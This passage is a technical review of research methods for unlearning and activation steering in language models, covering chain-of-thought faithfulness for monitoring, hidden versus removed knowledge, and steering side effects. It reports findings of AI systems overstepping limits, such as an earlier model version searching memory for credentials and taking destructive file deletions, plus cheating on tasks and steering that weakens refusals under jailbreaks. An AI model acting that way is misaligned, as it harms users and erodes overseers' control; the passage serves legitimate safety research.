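Across all 20 algorithms, step-by-step hints raised this model's average success rate from 30.1% to 72.5%, so unlearning had not destroyed its ability to program. But these hints only test whether the model can carry out an algorithm, and it might still have become worse at searching for one. With Hierholzer's algorithm, the model usually failed even when given the steps, so its failure without hints is almost no evidence about whether it could invent the algorithm.

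Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the models' ability to invent these algorithms. Leftover knowledge does raise the rate, but the training also rewarded the models for avoiding the algorithm, and this avoidance could carry over to programming and lower the rate. To reduce this risk, Zhao and colleagues kept the programming tasks out of the unlearning data. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and only blocked words related to the algorithm's name. Recovery rates still fell by 19–39%, even though the models had lost no knowledge. The measured rate could therefore be above or below the true one. Results from models this small are also weak evidence about much larger ones.

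### Unlearning one step of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers want to monitor models by reading it, but this works only if it is faithful, meaning it reflects what the answer depends on.

*Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model relies on its written reasoning by unlearning one sentence at a time. Suppose a model answers that Eminem would not do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one of its steps is that being a skilled rapper doesn't make him good at maths. The researchers train the model to make that sentence less likely, then ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, and they count a chain as faithful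 if at least one of its steps is. Across four models and four sets of multiple-choice questions, 22–71% of chains were faithful by this standard.

Knowledge that remains after unlearning lowers the faithfulness score. On average, unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by only 19–72%, depending on the model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues did not aim for 100% because that would probably have damaged the model's fluency. If the answer stays the same after unlearning, the model may still have the knowledge, it may reach the answer another way, or its written reasoning may be unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore describe the score as a lower bound on faithfulness.

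Collateral damage raises the score, so the lower bound holds only if there is little damage. As a check, they gave each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset, and on average 95–99% of the answers stayed the same. But a chain has about eight steps, and each one is a new chance for the answer to change. If damage alone changes 3% of answers each time, and the changes are independent, the share of chains that look faithful by accident is

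$$1 - 0.97^8 \approx 22\%.$$

Comparing single steps avoids this problem. For Llama 3 8B on a set of school science questions, unlearning a step changed the answer to its own question in 19.8% of cases but changed only 1.7% of answers to other questions, so general damage to the model explains little of the effect.

An off-target effect could explain more of the result. Some reasoning steps state the answer, so unlearning one of them also trains the model against that answer, whether or not the earlier reasoning mattered. A stricter control would be to unlearn a sentence that is on the same subject but irrelevant to the question.

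The score also depends heavily on the strength of the unlearning. In a trial on 30 questions, increasing the strength raised the share of Llama 3 8B's chains counted as faithful from 33% to 97%, but the share of other answers left unchanged fell from 95% to 60%. Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.93 between how much unlearning suppressed a step and how often the answer changed, which they took as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also does more damage, so the correlation could appear even if the chains were not faithful. Their main results are more convincing because they fixed the strength in advance, choosing the most effective setting that left about 95% of other answers unchanged.

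A common alternative test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, the test counts its reasoning as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that at least 80% of chains of thought failed this test in every setting. They then applied the unlearning test to the chains that failed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of those they could assess counted as faithful.

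These results are compatible, since a chain of thought can omit the hint and still contain steps that affect the answer. But an answer that a model adopted because of a hint may be easier to change than an ordinary one. If so, the rate at which ordinary answers change would underestimate how many of the changes to hinted answers come from damage.

### Has the model lost the knowledge or learned to hide it?

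A model that stops giving an answer may have lost the knowledge (removal) or only stopped expressing it (suppression). Researchers can check by training the unlearned model briefly on other material and testing it again. If it then gives answers it had stopped giving, and couldn't have learned or guessed them from that material, the knowledge was still in its weights.

Deeb and Roger used this approach in 2024. They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest, and the models recovered many of those too. They also found that training on unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions, as Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) recount in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

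Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, ran similar tests on facts about celebrities. Six existing methods reduced Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on these facts from 92% to 0%. After retraining on a tenth of the forgotten facts, accuracy on the others was 18–68%, depending on the method, and after retraining on ordinary instructions it was 14–33%. Because accuracy started at zero, any disturbance to the model could only raise it, so some of the smaller increases may come from lucky guesses.

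To find out why the facts came back, they estimated each neuron's influence on the forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. Neurons with a positive product support the answer, and those with a negative product oppose it. Removing the knowledge should weaken the support, but with most methods the opposition grew more than the support shrank. This suggests that unlearning had mainly trained neurons to mask the answer. Penalizing new opposition reduced recovery to 15% after retraining on forgotten facts and 13% after retraining on instructions. The influence scores are only local estimates, but the lower recovery supports the masking explanation.

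Whether unlearned knowledge returns after retraining depends less on the topic of the new data than researchers had thought. In an earlier benchmark, retraining on related topics restored the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues showed that this comparison was unfair because larger datasets gave the model more training steps. With equal numbers of steps, the advantage of related topics largely disappeared. In one benchmark, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text on the forgotten topic.

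Yoon and colleagues made a model unlearn facts about ten invented authors, then tested whether retraining would bring back the authors' names. Retraining on similarly worded questions about different authors restored more names than retraining on other facts about the same authors. Unlearning had suppressed the stock phrasing of the answers more than the names themselves. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, the model forgot the names faster and was much less likely to recover them. Researchers who use the same wording for unlearning and testing can therefore mistake a suppressed sentence pattern for a lost fact.

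In February 2026, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied recovery in two-layer networks, which are simple enough for researchers to read the knowledge directly from the weights. Each network had learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "inputs 2, 4, 5 and 12 are all true". The researchers made it forget one clause in one of three ways:

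- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the target clause.
- Task-vector subtraction measures how the weights change when a network learns the target better, then applies the opposite change.
- Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one, using only data without the target.

The table shows how far each method moved the weights that encode the clause, where 0 means their pattern is unchanged and 1 means it is unrelated to the original. It also shows how often the networks returned to recognising the clause in at least 80% of cases within 60 passes through the retraining data.

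| Method | Distance from original weights | Recovered from other clauses only | Recovered from all clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 46% | 100% |
| Task-vector subtraction | 0.004–0.017 | 83% | 100% |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 0% | 0% |

After gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction, retraining moved the weights back along almost exactly the line along which unlearning had moved them. For task-vector subtraction, the component of the retraining movement along that line averaged 0.91 to 1.00 of the movement's total length. A random movement would average about 0.42 for a clause with four inputs, so random drift is a poor explanation for the recovery.

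The distilled networks recovered the clause when they were retrained on it alone, but not when it was mixed with the other clauses. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the networks' new encoding doesn't easily accommodate another clause. A network may therefore relearn something slowly either because it has no trace of it or because it has trouble fitting it in. It is also unclear how far results from two-layer networks apply to language models.

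### Comparing suppression with real ignorance

Interpreting any of these tests requires knowing how a model that never learned the facts would score. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught GPT-2 small and Qwen3-0.6B the birthplaces of invented people, and trained other copies on data that left out the people to be forgotten. Kaleem also created a known case of suppression by freezing the lower layers of some models during unlearning, so those layers still computed exactly what they had before and the facts were still there.

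The answers barely distinguished the suppressed models from those that had never learned the facts, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 (0.5 is chance). Probes, relearning tests and a method that reads predictions from the middle layers did better, at 0.65 to 1.00.

But these checks disagreed about ordinary unlearning methods, so a clean probe result is not enough to show that knowledge has been removed. In Qwen3 models unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Tutek and colleagues also used, probes found little more than in a model that had never learned the facts. Yet after training on half of the unlearned facts, these models improved on the other half much more than the never-taught model did. On a scale where the never-taught model's gain is 0% and the gain of a model that had never unlearned anything is 100%, their gain was 70–84%, although the scores for individual people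 overlapped a lot.

Kaleem also found clear evidence that unlearning can overshoot. A GPT-2 model that had never learned the facts gave the correct city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats. (Losing one nat divides a probability by about 2.7.) After NPO, the averages were −33 and −36 nats in two runs. Some of this was general damage, since log-probabilities also fell for people that none of the models had learned about, but those of the forgotten answers fell by 8–10 nats more. If the same happens in a rediscovery test like Yang's, the unlearned model has to overcome a bias against the answer, unlike a model that never learned it.

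### Measuring how deep unlearning goes

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, May 2026) introduced the unlearning depth score, which estimates how much of the forgotten knowledge can still be recovered from each layer. The method needs three models: a full model trained on all the data, a retained model trained without the data to be forgotten, and the unlearned model.

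In the first stage, the researcher runs the full model on a question with its correct answer, then repeats the run with one layer's residual stream copied from the retained model. The copying affects only the positions where the model predicts the answer. The fall in the answer's log-probability, $\Delta_1$, shows how much the full model's layer contributes that the retained model's layer lacks. In the second stage, the researcher copies the same layer from the unlearned model and measures the fall again, which gives $\Delta_2$. The layer erasure ratio is

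$$\text{LER} = \frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1}, \quad \text{limited to the range from 0 to 1}.$$

If patching from the retained model costs 2.0 nats and patching from the unlearned model costs 0.5, the ratio is 0.25. By this measure, unlearning has erased a quarter of the knowledge at that layer. The full score is an average over layers weighted by $\Delta_1$, leaving out layers where $\Delta_1$ is 0.05 or less. Suppose a second layer costs 1.0 nat in both stages, so that its ratio is 1. The score is then

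$$\frac{2.0 \times 0.25 + 1.0 \times 1}{2.0 + 1.0} = 0.5.$$

Lee and colleagues checked the score on models with a known training history. Models trained without half of the forget set scored 0.46 to 0.50, as they should. The score also separated 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.971, the highest of the 20 measures compared.

On 150 unlearned models, the score often detected knowledge that other checks had missed. One model had been trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about the authors it was meant to forget. It scored 0.62 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type, such as names and book titles. The training had changed the model's answers about most facts but left the facts almost intact inside it.

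The depth score is a patching measurement, so it can be wrong if the full model processes the copied state abnormally. If unlearning scrambles the activations, patching will hurt the full model's performance whether or not the knowledge is gone, and the score will overstate erasure. This is a particular concern with representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes activations on the forget data towards a random direction. In Kaleem's tests, probes found no more trace of the facts in an RMU model than in one that had never learned them, but the RMU model relearned them faster than even the model that had never unlearned them.

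Capping the ratio at 1 also hides overshooting. If patching from the retained model causes a loss of 2.0 nats and patching from the unlearned model causes a loss of 6.0, the ratio is capped at 1, the same value as for perfect erasure. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they have tested the score on only one benchmark.

### Choosing a reference model

The depth score treats a model retrained without the forget set as the standard for successful unlearning. Other references answer different questions.

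| Reference model | What the comparison can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | Whether unlearning cancelled the effect of those documents | Other documents may have taught the same thing |
| Trained on data filtered for the whole topic | What a model without the knowledge can do | The filter may leave some of the topic in or take out too much |
| Unlearned an unrelated topic | What the unlearning procedure does whatever its target | Whether the target knowledge is gone |

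Retraining a model without the forget set is different from filtering out the whole subject whenever the forget set is only a sample of what the model read on that subject. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for cancelling the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent. Suppose the forget set contains 50 web pages about KMP, but the training data contains 5,000. A model retrained without the 50 pages will still learn the algorithm from the other 4,950, so it is the wrong reference for Yang's test. That test needs a model whose training data includes none of the 5,000 pages and nothing else in the forget-closure.

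Even when the comparison is with the right retrained model, a difference doesn't always mean that the unlearned model has leftover knowledge. Retraining with a different random seed gives slightly different results, so Kaleem trained three never-taught versions of each model to see how much they varied. Training order can also cause differences. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) concludes that after training in several stages, an unlearning method that uses only the forget data and ignores the order of training can't always match a retrained model.

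Retraining is usually too expensive for the largest models. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends that researchers in this situation either state and justify a substitute reference or claim only that the model no longer discloses the information. For the depth score, Lee and colleagues found that the second stage alone ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full method did (a rank correlation of 0.994), which is enough to compare unlearning methods. But without the first stage, a second-stage result of 0.5 nats could mean that unlearning erased a quarter of the knowledge or all of it.

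A model that has unlearned an unrelated topic is much easier to make. Like a random-direction control, it shows the general effects of the procedure. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) used one to isolate the change in activations that unlearning causes regardless of its target. Reversing this change in a model that had unlearned different authors brought back some of that model's forgotten answers. This is further evidence that unlearning often works by general suppression.

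The same kind of reference would help with the rediscovery experiments. Zhao and colleagues could make a model unlearn a different algorithm of similar difficulty, then test it on the KMP problems. If this model also failed, the unlearning procedure would be a likely cause, and the original failure would be poor evidence that the model can't invent KMP. If it succeeded, general damage would be a less likely explanation, but a specific bias against KMP could still explain the original failure.

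## What does a steering vector change besides its target?

Unlike unlearning, steering does not change a model's weights, so a researcher can test the same model on the same prompts with the vector at several strengths or reversed. But most steering vectors change much more than the property they are named after, and any of these other changes could cause the behaviour the researcher attributes to the target.

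### How the examples shape the vector

Researchers usually build a steering vector from pairs of examples that differ in the target property. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use a common version called contrastive activation addition. Each pair consists of a multiple-choice question $p$ with two answers, $y_+$, which shows the trait, and $y_-$, which shows its opposite. The researcher records the activation $h$ at the answer letter and averages the differences over all $N$ pairs:

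$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum \big[h(p, y_+) - h(p, y_-)\big].$$

Averaging cancels differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but it keeps every difference that tends to go the same way. Suppose a researcher wants an honesty vector, and the honest answers in the examples also tend to be more cautious. If their activations are on average 3 units higher along an honesty direction and 2 units higher along a caution direction, then

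$$v = 3\,w_{\text{honesty}} + 2\,w_{\text{caution}},$$

and adding the vector makes the model more cautious as well. Collecting ten times as many pairs of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

Better examples would reduce side effects but not eliminate them, because directions for different features can overlap. In the toy models that Shi and colleagues review, a nonlinear readout can suppress small interference from overlapping features. Take the earlier example of two directions with an overlap of 0.3, and suppose that readings below 0.5 have no effect on later layers. A push of 1 unit along one direction gives a reading of 0.3 along the other, which is below the threshold, but a push of 10 units gives a reading of 3, which is above it. Strong steering could therefore cause side effects that the same feature never has at its natural strength.

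### Fluency, ability and related behaviour

Steering can cause collateral damage by making a model less fluent, less capable or both. For example, a steered model may still write fluently but do worse at mathematics. Steering can also have off-target effects, such as making the model flatter users more, without reducing its fluency or ability.

How much ability a model loses depends on the steering method. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave steered models four standard tests of reading and knowledge. Contrastive activation addition often left the scores of Llama models close to normal. Vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, lowered scores more, and more consistently.

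A specific side effect can stay hidden until the prompts change, as Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, showed. They steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Then they checked three kinds of specificity:

- *General specificity* means that fluency and unrelated abilities stay the same.
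- *Control specificity* means that a closely related behaviour stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse harmful requests.
- *Robust specificity* means that the related behaviour also survives a change in the prompts. Here, the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors, before and after steering.

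| Model | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge test | Safe responses to harmful requests | The same, with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 15 to 28 points, even though Goyal and Daumé had included refusals of harmful requests among the examples to preserve them. Four other steering methods had the same problem. In the Qwen model, jailbreak text moved the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests probably also makes it more likely to answer harmful requests that contain jailbreak text.

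Steering models to trust a supplied document over their own memory produced a similar pattern. The models still answered well without a document, but irrelevant text misled them more easily. Many alignment tests use unusual or adversarial prompts, so checking for side effects only on ordinary prompts can miss those that affect the result.

### Side effects across many behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for side effects in 17 datasets covering seven areas, including bias, reasoning and social behaviour. They used five methods to steer three main models towards answering harmful requests, making fewer things up or showing less bias. They summarised the side effects as

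$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum (\text{score after} - \text{score before})^2},$$

where the sum covers the $n$ datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by 0, 0, +10 and −10 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 7.1.

Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. The largest effects were on social behaviours, such as flattery, and on moral and political judgements, where entanglement exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other models. A reasoning test is therefore a poor way to check for the side effects that alignment researchers most need to know about.

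The side effects also differed between models and methods. Steering models away from contradicting a supplied text moved Gemma 2 2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. When Siu and colleagues steered the Llama model away from unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of supplied texts and another increased them. A researcher therefore can't assume that two vectors with the same target have the same side effects.

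Ong, Sim and colleagues (August 2026) measured side effects in much more detail in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and admitting uncertainty, and kept those that reliably changed their own target (52, 52 and 47 vectors in three models). They applied each vector to up to 96 prompts at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent. Another language model scored every response on all 67 behaviours, on a scale from 1 to 4. For each vector and behaviour, they calculated how steeply the score rose or fell as the strength increased.

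Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a reliable effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per vector. The median reliable effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007.

Many of these effects have a common source. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the whole matrix, and it mostly separated elaborate answers from terse ones. Two vectors with unrelated names can therefore both change a behaviour by making the model elaborate more. The pattern reflects more than response length, which explained at most 19% of the effects. But about half of the reliable effects remained largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

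Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, but this similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

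Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by estimating how a vector changes as it passes through the layers. From ordinary, unsteered text, they learned a linear map $W$ from the steered layer to a later one, and a probe $r_j$ for each behaviour $j$. The predicted effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j.$$

For the strongest predicted effects, the method got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method can help researchers decide which behaviours to check, but it doesn't predict the absolute size of an effect, so they can't use it to subtract a side effect from a result.

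### Does prompting cause fewer side effects?

Researchers can also change a model's behaviour by prompting it. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. It scored each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed a target concept, and averaged eleven side effects on language quality, ability, safety and reliability.

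Some activation methods expressed the concept more clearly than the best prompting method, but those methods all caused larger side effects on this average. Some activation methods beat prompting on an older benchmark that counts only fluency and relevance as side effects. The ranking changes when a benchmark counts more side effects, which is a good reason to distrust claims of precise steering that rest on two or three checks.

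Side effects also grew when the prompts were in a language other than English. In the smaller model, a difference-of-means vector raised expression of the concept by 0.31 points both in English and in four other languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, on a similar scale. With prompting instead of the vector, the loss rose from 0.11 to 0.20.

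Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. A general disturbance would have a similar effect in both directions, so the gains came from something specific in the vector. A researcher who looks only for lower scores could miss this kind of side effect.

Prompting still can't replace steering in every experiment, because a prompt gives the model new information, and the model may respond to being told something.

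### Overlap with refusal

Off-target effects on refusal are a particular problem for tests that count misbehaviour, such as the earlier one with a vector meant to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors for traits and opinions with no explicit connection to refusal on six models. Some vectors made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, and others made them less likely to. They also estimated a refusal direction from the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In the test with the clearest effects, a vector's overlap with this direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on compliance in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

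Subtracting the part of each vector that overlaps with the refusal direction reduced these effects by only 11–25% on average, though it should have removed most of them if the overlap were the cause. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The overlap may also partly reflect some other difference between the vectors. Ong and colleagues tested a much wider range of behaviours and found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. They used different prompts and measures, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other, but a small overlap is not enough to show that a vector leaves refusal unchanged.

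*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) learns which part of each vector weakens safety instead of assuming that it lies along the refusal direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering with a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised the average attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing an average of the parts learned for three other behaviours reduced the increase to 4.7 points and kept the intended effect. Removing the part learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought the success rate below that of the unsteered model. In a measurement, this added safety would be a new side effect.

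### When the model answers less often

A vector can also change a score by changing how often the model answers at all. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, an October 2026 study, found this problem in BBQ, a standard test of social bias. Each question has "unknown" as one of three options. In ambiguous questions the text doesn't settle the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The bias score for these questions is

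$$\text{score} = a \times (2q - 1),$$

where $a$ is the share of questions to which the model gives some other answer, and $q$ is the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. If $a$ is 0.9 and $q$ is 0.7, the score is 0.36. If steering halves $a$ and leaves $q$ the same, the score falls to 0.18, although the model's preference for stereotyped answers hasn't changed.

Li, Song and colleagues built a vector from the average difference between stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then subtracted a multiple of each activation's component along it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score on ambiguous questions fell in all 11 categories of bias, by 0.143 on average. A second score, which covers questions where the text settles the answer and excludes "unknown" responses, fell in only eight categories, by 0.020 on average.

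For age, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 0.344 to 0.101, while the share of questions answered fell from 97.9% to 65.2%. If the model's preference for stereotyped answers had not changed, the lower answer rate would have reduced the score to about 0.229, which accounts for just under half of the fall. The rest could be a real change in preference, or the model may have stopped answering the questions that most often produced stereotyped answers. On questions with a clear answer, the bias score for age rose slightly.

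The steered model also answered less often when it should have. In a sample of 1,500 questions with clear answers, 20.8% of its responses switched to "unknown". Still, a lower answer rate usually explained only part of the change. It accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of the 99 combinations of settings, and for all of it in 11%.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the answer rate and the score on ambiguous questions hardly changed, but bias on questions with clear answers fell in all six categories tested. Researchers therefore have to measure the answer rate separately for each model.

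The examples again cause part of the problem. In the Qwen model, the contrast vector was almost at right angles to the direction that most directly changes the preference between the two answers. A vector based on that direction changed the preference four times as much as the contrast vector did, and the answer rate one-fourteenth as much.

The same problem can affect any measured rate of misbehaviour. Suppose a model attempts 80% of its tasks and cheats on a quarter of those, so it cheats on 20% of all tasks. If a vector makes it attempt only 40%, and it still cheats on a quarter of those, the overall rate falls to 10% without the model becoming any more honest.

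### One direction, several meanings

Researchers often treat the strength of a vector as the amount of a concept, so that a longer honesty vector means more honesty. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) showed that this assumption can fail completely. He trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and one of those tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together.

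An invented example shows how strength can change a vector's meaning. Suppose that later neurons respond to a vector of strength $\alpha$ by producing

$$\text{task 1} = \max(0, \alpha) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 1), \qquad \text{task 2} = \max(0, \alpha - 1).$$

Changing a steering vector's strength can change what the model does, even if the direction stays the same. At strength 1, the values are 1 for task 1 and 0 for task 2. At strength 2, they are 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2.

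One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural because he optimised them to have these effects. He replies that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that favours averages of activations, and that trained vectors steer better. His experiments show that a direction needn't have one meaning, but they don't show how often ordinary vectors behave like this. Ong and colleagues found that behaviour changed almost linearly with the strength of difference-of-means vectors. But their results cover moderate strengths and average over many prompts, so they don't rule out a reversal on a particular prompt.

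Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes such reversals in a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found, rather than one trained for the purpose. Anthropic labelled the feature "unsafe and risky code". In one coding session, an earlier version of the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that it didn't have. Weakening the feature made the model less likely to search, and it continued the task by ordinary means. Strengthening the feature also made it less likely to search, but because it flagged the task as unsafe and refused.

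In some other situations, strengthening the feature moderately made misbehaviour more common, and strengthening it further made misbehaviour less common. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the action and its wrongness, and that the wrongness has the stronger effect at high strength. An experimenter who tried only one strength could conclude either that the feature causes misbehaviour or that the feature prevents it.

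### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

The same system card reports an experiment on what makes the model take destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Anthropic cut off real coding sessions just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue each one many times. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Vectors for negative emotions such as frustration and paranoia made them less common, as did vectors for careful personas such as "perfectionist" and "analytical".

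Differences in deliberation may explain these results. The positive vectors made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, while the negative and careful vectors made it more likely to. Anthropic also found that deliberation generally reduces destructive actions, and suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act immediately. If this explanation is right, a "relaxed" vector has its effect by making the model deliberate less, and any other vector that did the same would have a similar effect.

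The pattern fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that deliberation accounts for the whole effect. Suppose the unsteered model deliberates in 60% of runs, and acts destructively in 10% of runs with deliberation and 50% of runs without. Its overall rate is

$$0.6 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 26\%.$$

If a model shows a behavior in 10% of runs with deliberation and 50% of runs without it, a steering vector that lowers the share of runs with deliberation to 30% and changes nothing else should raise the overall rate to 38%. If the measured rate were 48%, the other 10 points would have some other cause. This calculation assumes that deliberation causes the difference between 10% and 50%, which may be wrong if the model deliberates more in situations where it would have been careful anyway.

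There may be another cause. In a separate experiment on emotion vectors in Claude, Anthropic had the model choose between pairs of activities. Steering with a positive emotion while the model read one option made it prefer that option more. A positive vector might therefore also make a destructive action more attractive, however long the model thinks about it.

It is also unclear whether the vectors represent emotions. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that researchers built them from stories about characters who feel a given emotion. These stories also differ in the situations they describe, so a "relaxed" vector may partly represent a situation without obstacles. Peiris notes that the paranoia and perfectionism vectors had the same effect, even though paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait. This would be expected if both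 vectors put the model in a situation that calls for care. This explanation is compatible with the one about deliberation, because a vector that represents a situation could still affect the model's action through deliberation.

Researchers could test the deliberation explanation by making the model think for the same length of time with and without the emotion vectors. If the vectors then stopped affecting destructive actions, the amount of deliberation would be enough to explain their effect. If they still had an effect, they must also change what the model thinks or how it chooses.

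## What should a steering result be compared with?

Any strong enough push on a model's activations will change what the model writes, so we can conclude little from a change in behaviour after steering until we know what a different push would have done. Researchers usually compare the steering vector with a random vector of the same length. If the steering vector has a much larger effect, they tend to conclude that the effect is specific to the concept the vector is named after.

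*Angular Steering* (2025) is a typical case. Its method rotates activations within a plane that contains a refusal direction. The control rotated them within a plane spanned by two random directions, which had little or no effect in five of the six models. So rotating activations in an arbitrary plane usually doesn't change refusal. But this control can't rule out that a plane containing a different meaningful direction, such as one for caution, might have worked as well.

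### Why random vectors are easy to beat

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction chosen in advance. Take a random vector of length one in $d$ dimensions. The squares of its coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. We are free to draw the first axis along the steering vector, and the first coordinate is then the cosine between the two vectors. Its typical size is

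$$|\cos| \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

That is 0.71 in 2 dimensions, 0.1 in 100, and 0.014 in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of the open model Qwen3-14B.

A random vector contains almost none of the target concept, which makes it a reasonable control for the effect of perturbing the model in no particular direction. But it also contains almost none of any other concept, so many steering vectors for the wrong concept would outperform it too.

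*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with function vectors, which are meant to make a model carry out a particular task, and compared each with four other vectors of equal length. In a Llama model, the right function vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, and none of the others exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, but three of the comparison vectors, none of them random, had larger effects of 0.612 to 0.665. The fourth was a random vector, with an effect of only 0.175. An experimenter who had tried only the random vector would have wrongly concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the right vector.

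Random vectors can also have effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards and away from a category of event labelled "social". At one of the higher strengths, a single random vector lowered the rate of such events by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that random vector, steering towards social events raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the changes were +17.1 and −24.4, so which of the two looks stronger depends on the baseline. With only one random vector, we can't tell whether the 6.6-point drop comes from disturbing the model in general or from something peculiar to that vector, so researchers need to test a sample of random vectors.

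### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Later layers don't respond equally to all directions. They may ignore a push of 10 units along one direction and change most of their predictions after a push of 1 unit along another. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, therefore match vectors by how much they disturb the model's predictions, not by length. They define the dose of a vector $v$ added with strength $c$ as

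$$\kappa = \text{average over neutral prompts of } \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{p_{cv}(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the unsteered model gives to the next token $x$, and $p_{cv}(x)$ is the probability after steering. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the steered model gives less probability to tokens that the unsteered model would have written. For a choice between two equally likely tokens, a divergence of 0.1 means a shift from 50–50 to about 71–29. The neutral prompts have nothing to do with the behaviour under study, so the dose measures what the vector does elsewhere.

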